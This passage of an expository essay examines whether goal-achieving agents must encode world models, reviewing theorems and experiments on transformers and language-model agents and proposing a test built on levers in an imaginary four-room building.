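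Harwood and colleagues write that this class of goals "feels unnatural" and that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling individual transition probabilities. Nayebi calls the goals in his own theorems prediction tasks. Richens and colleagues themselves raise a similar objection to some research on networks' internal activations, in which researchers alter what appears to be a network's world model and check that its behaviour adapts. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts well to such changes must already have a causal model.

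The charge of circularity is only partly right. The conclusion of any valid proof follows from its assumptions, so the question is whether one can accept the assumptions without already accepting the conclusion. One can here, because an observer can check that an agent chooses good branches without any opinion about what the agent knows. The theorem also shows that the choices together give an estimate of P with a known margin of error, although each one only compares two chances. Theorem 2 shows that perfect choices on one-step goals would not be enough to give such an estimate.

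The objection counts against the popular reading of the theorem, that anything good at achieving goals must have a world model. Nayebi replies that "necessity is task-relative", meaning that different tasks require different knowledge. This defends the theorem by narrowing its conclusion. The proof gives no reason to expect an agent to model probabilities that its goals don't require it to compare. Harwood and colleagues avoid the unnatural goals by studying a single reward, but reach a correspondingly weaker conclusion.

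### How close ordinary instructions come

Some ordinary instructions do require an agent to weigh probabilities. Suppose a user wants a file uploaded within the hour. The agent has time either for m tries on a fast server, where each try succeeds with probability P, or for one try on a slow server that works 90% of the time. A perfect agent chooses the fast server when

1 − (1 − P)ᵐ > 0.9.

If it chooses the slow server when there is time for three tries and the fast one when there is time for four, P must be between about 0.44 and 0.54. Varying the deadline therefore bounds P in the same way as varying the threshold in a diagnostic goal, and the request is a natural one.

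The estimate is much less precise for an imperfect agent. If δ = 0.2, choosing four tries with the fast server shows only that P is at least 0.27. Choosing the slow server shows nothing about P, because its 90% chance of success is always at least 80% of the best possible chance. If the slow server worked only half of the time, choosing it instead of four tries with the fast server would show that P is at most 0.22.

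The two branches of a diagnostic goal cannot both be likely to succeed, so choosing the worse one substantially lowers the chance of success unless their chances are close. In everyday work, several approaches are often likely to succeed, so an agent can do well without knowing their exact odds. The instruction to fix or report a test is an extreme case, because reporting almost always works. People also tend to give agents jobs that agents usually complete, which makes success weaker evidence of what the agents know.

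Ordinary instructions therefore cover only some of the goals the theorems require. They test an agent's knowledge of common operations most strictly when time or money is short and success is uncertain. But they hardly test its knowledge of outcomes nobody asks for, such as how often a clean-up command deletes the wrong file. A coding agent could complete nearly all its assignments and still estimate that probability poorly.

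## What tests on language models show and what a direct test would need

Success at ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how well a model knows the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. Several research groups have tested that knowledge more directly, but most of their tests measure something other than the world model in the theorems.

### Good routes from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. They represented the street map as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and each ride as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. A network trained only on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. Almost all of its turns were legal, and a linear classifier could identify the taxi's current intersection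 from the network's activations 91% of the time.

The network still did not have a consistent map. Two rides that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same turns from there on. The network scored 0.10 on a measure of this consistency that runs from 0 to 1.

The researchers exposed the problem by forcing detours on a second network, trained on roughly shortest routes. They replaced some of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely. Replacing 1% of turns cut its share of valid routes from 96% to 64%, and replacing 10% cut it to 4%. A third network, trained on random walks through the city, produced valid routes much more often under detours.

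These networks are closer to the theorem's agent than most predictors are, because they receive a goal and return actions. Each turn has only one possible result, so every transition probability is 0 or 1, which makes the error bound in the 2025 theorem zero. A network with a failure rate below one on all goals up to depth three would therefore have to encode the map perfectly. But the taxi networks can only receive single destinations, which are goals of depth one, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that depth. The networks also fail at many of these goals when detours force them off the routes they would have chosen.

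The same paper tested chat models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. However, when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 for consistency. The test covers logic rather than the effects of actions, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

### Orbits without gravity

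Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of these formulas depended only on the mass of one body.

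Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. When they trained networks that had learned from lists of moves to draw the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Shai and colleagues, by contrast, found that their networks kept distinctions that the next prediction did not require. They looked for information in a network's activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested how a network generalizes when it learns a new task from a little data. Both findings may be right, because a network may contain information that does not guide what it learns next.

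Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit network's design. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and only partly learned from the data which bins were neighbours. A transformer that used continuous coordinates and was trained with noise added to its inputs learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues also limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did.

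This disagreement does not affect the theorems. Their world model is a table of what follows what, and a network that predicts positions accurately has such a table whether it fits ellipses or calculates forces. The orbit network also takes no actions, so it is not the kind of agent the theorems cover. The force test measures whether a model's knowledge carries over to new questions, which none of the theorems guarantees.

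### Language models as simulators

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to simulate text environments. The model reads the interaction so far and the agent's next action, then predicts the environment's response and whether the task is complete. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the real response exactly. The same models attempted tasks in these environments as agents. The table gives some results for ALFWorld, where an agent does household chores by typing commands.

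| Model | Responses predicted, no examples | Responses predicted, three examples | Tasks completed as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 77% | 82% |

Without examples, GPT-5 was both the worst simulator and the best agent of the seven models tested. The same was true in SciWorld, an environment for simple science experiments. GPT-5 predicted 13% of responses and completed 68% of the tasks, while GPT-4o-mini predicted 41% of responses and completed 13% of the tasks.

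Much of GPT-5's error probably comes from wording, since three examples nearly doubled its ALFWorld score but can't have taught it much about the environment. *COMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer measure that compares only the facts an action changed. A model that predicts a drawer will stay shut when the agent opens it scores zero, however well it describes the rest of the room.

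A good agent may also have little need to predict responses in detail. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, cite the 2025 theorem in support of world models, but argue that predicting the output of tools has limited value when an agent can run them. That output can be hard to predict, because search results depend on rankings that nobody outside the search company can see, and the output of a test depends on the state of the whole machine. The researchers instead trained a model to predict whether a proposed action would help with the task.

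Training can greatly improve a model's ability to simulate an environment. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 recorded interactions per environment, after which it correctly predicted more than 98% of responses in ALFWorld and SciWorld. But these environments mostly follow fixed rules, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can assign the right probability to an event that has a 30% chance of happening.

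### Agents that can look ahead

An agent with a good simulator may not benefit from it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models an exact copy of their environment, where the models could try out actions before taking them. The tasks were two grid puzzles, navigation through rooms and control of a robot arm. Average success fell for six of the nine models. GPT-4o dropped from 40% to 36%. Llama 4 Maverick, which used the copy in almost every task, dropped from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks and went from 47% to 48%. Requiring the models to simulate lowered success further. They often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress.

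Other experiments found that looking ahead helps. Li and colleagues tested agents in an online shop where a purchase ends the task. The agents checked each purchase with a trained simulator and went ahead only if it predicted success. With up to two checks, all seven agents did better, and GPT-4-turbo improved from 18% to 33%. A fixed rule determined when to simulate and how to use the result, whereas Qian and colleagues left most of this to the agent. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to imagine the result of each action before choosing, which raised its average success from 67.8% to 70.8% across household, science, shopping and tool-use tasks. The same model made both the predictions and the choices, so it must have had some useful knowledge that it did not fully use without the prompt.

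None of this shows whether a policy encodes transition probabilities. An agent that ignores an outside simulator may know its environment well enough to do without one, or may know it badly and be overconfident. Qian and colleagues' results do show that giving an agent a perfect model of its environment is not enough to produce good decisions.

### Whether training on tasks teaches prediction

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that work at a command line become better predictors as they become more competent, as one might expect if competence requires a world model. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 8,770 tasks, rewarding only success. Its success rate on similar new tasks rose from 34% to 55%, but how well it predicted the terminal's output in 2,168 records of another model's work stayed almost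 the same.

A second version was also trained to predict the terminal's output in the same attempts. It reached 64%, and its average loss on the other model's records fell from 0.29 to 0.07 per token, meaning the probability it gave the correct token rose from about 75% to about 93%. On less familiar tasks, that probability rose from about 63% to 73%. The first version had no such training, which probably explains why its predictions hardly changed.

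The first version may still have learned something about its environment, such as which commands work, without learning what the terminal prints. The model could already predict most of the output before this training, and the measure averages over every token, including file names and dates that don't affect any decision.

Training a model to predict its environment can make it worse at acting. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict ALFWorld's responses before showing it 32 examples of completed tasks. Its success rate was 3%, compared with 12% for a model that saw only the examples. A third model, which first learned from notes about what it needed to know before acting, such as which actions were possible, reached 25%. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on responses overtook the examples-only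 model, 77% to 74%, and the model trained on notes still had the highest rate, at 83%. Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, likewise report that predicting the environment's complete output during reinforcement learning sometimes produces worse agents than reinforcement learning alone. They get better results by training only on the parts of the output that matter for the agent's next response.

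These findings fit Nayebi's view that an agent has to make only the distinctions its tasks test. They count against inferring from an agent's success that it can accurately state what its environment will do next.

### Whether any result contradicts the theorems

No experiment can contradict a valid proof. If an agent meets a theorem's conditions, its choices encode the probabilities to within the stated error. An experiment can show either that a system does not meet the conditions, as with the taxi networks, or that it lacks some other property that people call a world model, such as a learned law of gravity or the ability to write out a terminal's response. The results for GPT-5 and the command-line agents are of the second kind, because nobody measured their failure rates on diagnostic goals.

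The experiments do count against two broader claims that the theorems don't imply: that good performance on a narrow set of goals guarantees a coherent map, and that better agents are always better simulators.

### Building a test environment

None of these experiments offered a language model diagnostic goals and then calculated probabilities from its first moves. Such a test could start with an imaginary building of four rooms, with a red, a blue and a green lever in each. Pulling a lever takes the player to one of the four rooms, possibly the same one, with fixed probabilities. A program draws all 48 probabilities, four for each of the 12 levers, at random, so the model cannot have read them anywhere. It keeps each at 5% or more, so the player can always get from any room to any other. After each pull, the program tells the model which room it is in.

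This environment satisfies the theorem's assumptions about states and transitions if the tester allows enough time for all the tries. Any failure to meet the remaining conditions must then come from the agent.

The test needs several versions, which differ in how the model learns the odds:

- The prompt states all 48 probabilities.
- The prompt contains a log of 1,200 random pulls, about 100 for each lever.
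- The prompt contains neither, but the model has trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks in the building, such as reaching the kitchen in as few pulls as possible.
- The model has no information about the levers.

If a model does badly even when it has all the probabilities, its problem is comparing odds or understanding the goals, and the other versions will reveal little about what it knows. Even a perfect statistician working from the log would make errors, with a standard error of about 0.05 for a probability of 0.3. The tester should therefore compare the model's estimates with the frequencies in the log as well as with the true values. Since a program pulled the levers at random, the log contains no expert choices that reveal hidden facts, which avoids the delusion in the two-door game. The version without information gives a baseline, because any apparent accuracy there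 comes from the procedure or lucky guesses.

### Posing the goals

For the green lever in the kitchen, a diagnostic goal in English could read: "Start by pulling the red or the blue lever. If you start with red, you must then pull the green lever in the kitchen 25 times and land in the hall at most 7 times. If you start with blue, you must then pull the green lever in the kitchen 25 times and land in the hall more than 7 times." The tester varies the threshold, which is 7 in this example, from 0 to 24 and repeats this for all 48 probabilities, which makes 1,200 goals. Sampling the first move 100 times for each goal takes 120,000 short runs.

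Half of the runs should list the two options in the opposite order, and half should swap the colours. Otherwise, a model that always takes the first option could appear to choose "at most" at every threshold, and the outsider would estimate the probability as 0. With the orders balanced, the same model would split its choices evenly at every threshold, and the outsider could see that they are uninformative.

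To compare English with formal notation, the tester needs goals that are short in both. A temporal-logic formula for 25 tries would be far too long, so the two-sequence goals, which offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, are more suitable. The theorem about two-sequence goals requires a deterministic policy, but a program that samples the model 100 times and takes the majority choice is very nearly deterministic. If the model makes the same choices in English and in notation, the result does not depend on one wording.

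### Measuring failure rates

The tester knows all the probabilities, so they can calculate the best possible chance of success on each goal and how much each wrong choice lowers it. Suppose P = 0.3 and the threshold is 6. The "more than" option has a 66% chance of success and the "at most" option 34%. A model that picks the better option in 80% of runs, and then carries out all the tries correctly, succeeds about 60% of the time. Its failure rate, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible 66%, is about 0.10. If it also loses count or stops early in a tenth of runs, regardless of how the tries are going, the failure rate rises to about 0.19.

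First moves alone therefore don't give the failure rate. The tester also has to let the model play a sample of goals to the end, for example 100 goals with 20 runs each. The highest of 1,200 measured failure rates tends to be too high, because it partly reflects an unlucky sample. The tester should therefore measure the worst goals again with new runs.

If the failure rates satisfy a theorem's condition for some lever, the recovered probability must lie within the theorem's bound, and an estimate clearly outside it would suggest a mistake in the test. Nobody can work out in advance how often a language model meets the condition, or how accurate its recovered probabilities are when it does not. In the 20-state experiment by Richens and colleagues, the recovered probabilities were fairly accurate even when the agents did not meet the condition, but those agents planned with an explicit model.

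### Comparing choices with stated probabilities

The tester asks the model in separate conversations how likely the green lever is to lead from the kitchen to the hall, because a model that has just stated a number may use it in its next choice. For a third estimate, the tester gives the model a transcript that ends with a pull of the lever, then reads off the probability it assigns to each room coming next, or samples many continuations and counts how often each room comes next.

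The errors in these estimates are more informative than their average accuracy. Suppose the lever led to the hall in 34% of the pulls in the log. If the model states 45% and its choices imply 44%, the same mistaken belief probably lies behind both. If it states 34% but its choices still imply 44%, it has information that its choices do not reflect, like the small models that calculated the right option in a bandit problem and then picked another. A match on one lever could be a coincidence, so the tester should check whether the errors in the stated and implied probabilities are correlated across all 48. The tester should also run the test with and without written reasoning, since writing down an estimate before choosing may bring the model's choices into line with it.

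### Which results would favour which view

| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| After training only on ordinary tasks, the model has low failure rates on nearly all diagnostic goals, and its choices give accurate probabilities | The theorem covers language-model agents |
| The model states and predicts the probabilities accurately, but its choices do not follow them and get worse when the prompt shows an earlier player choosing badly | A language model predicts text and does not pursue goals |
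| The model has low failure rates for some levers and high ones for others, and its reliability on ordinary tasks predicts which probabilities its choices get right | The guarantee holds only where the agent is reliable |

The first result would be much weaker evidence if the model could see the log, because it could then count the outcomes and calculate the odds. Its success would show statistical skill more than knowledge gained by pursuing goals. Training on ordinary tasks is a harder test. A player who wants to reach the kitchen quickly needs to know which lever is best but not its exact odds, and may never use the worst levers. Accurate probabilities for those levers would be surprising, and would support the broad claim that general competence comes with a world model.

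For the second result, the earlier player's bad choices should involve other levers and reveal nothing new about the building. A predictor would then have reason to keep choosing badly, but an agent that pursues its stated goal would not. The instruction should also say plainly that the model must try to succeed, because an agent might otherwise take the bad choices as a sign of what the user wants.

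The third result needs careful interpretation because part of it follows from the arithmetic. Wrong choices on diagnostic goals both raise the failure rate and distort the recovered probability, so failure rate and error in that probability will be related in any agent. The table therefore refers to reliability on ordinary tasks, which the tester can measure separately. If that reliability predicted the accuracy of the recovered probabilities, a company could use an agent's everyday record to judge where its model of the environment is accurate.

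Poor results in the imaginary building would not show how agents behave in familiar surroundings, where they can draw on what they have read. A second test could keep the same goals and calculations but use a computer that the tester can restart, with a program set to fail on 30% of runs and a download that times out on 10%. The tester could also check whether the model's choices reflect the failure rates on this machine or the usual rates for such programs.
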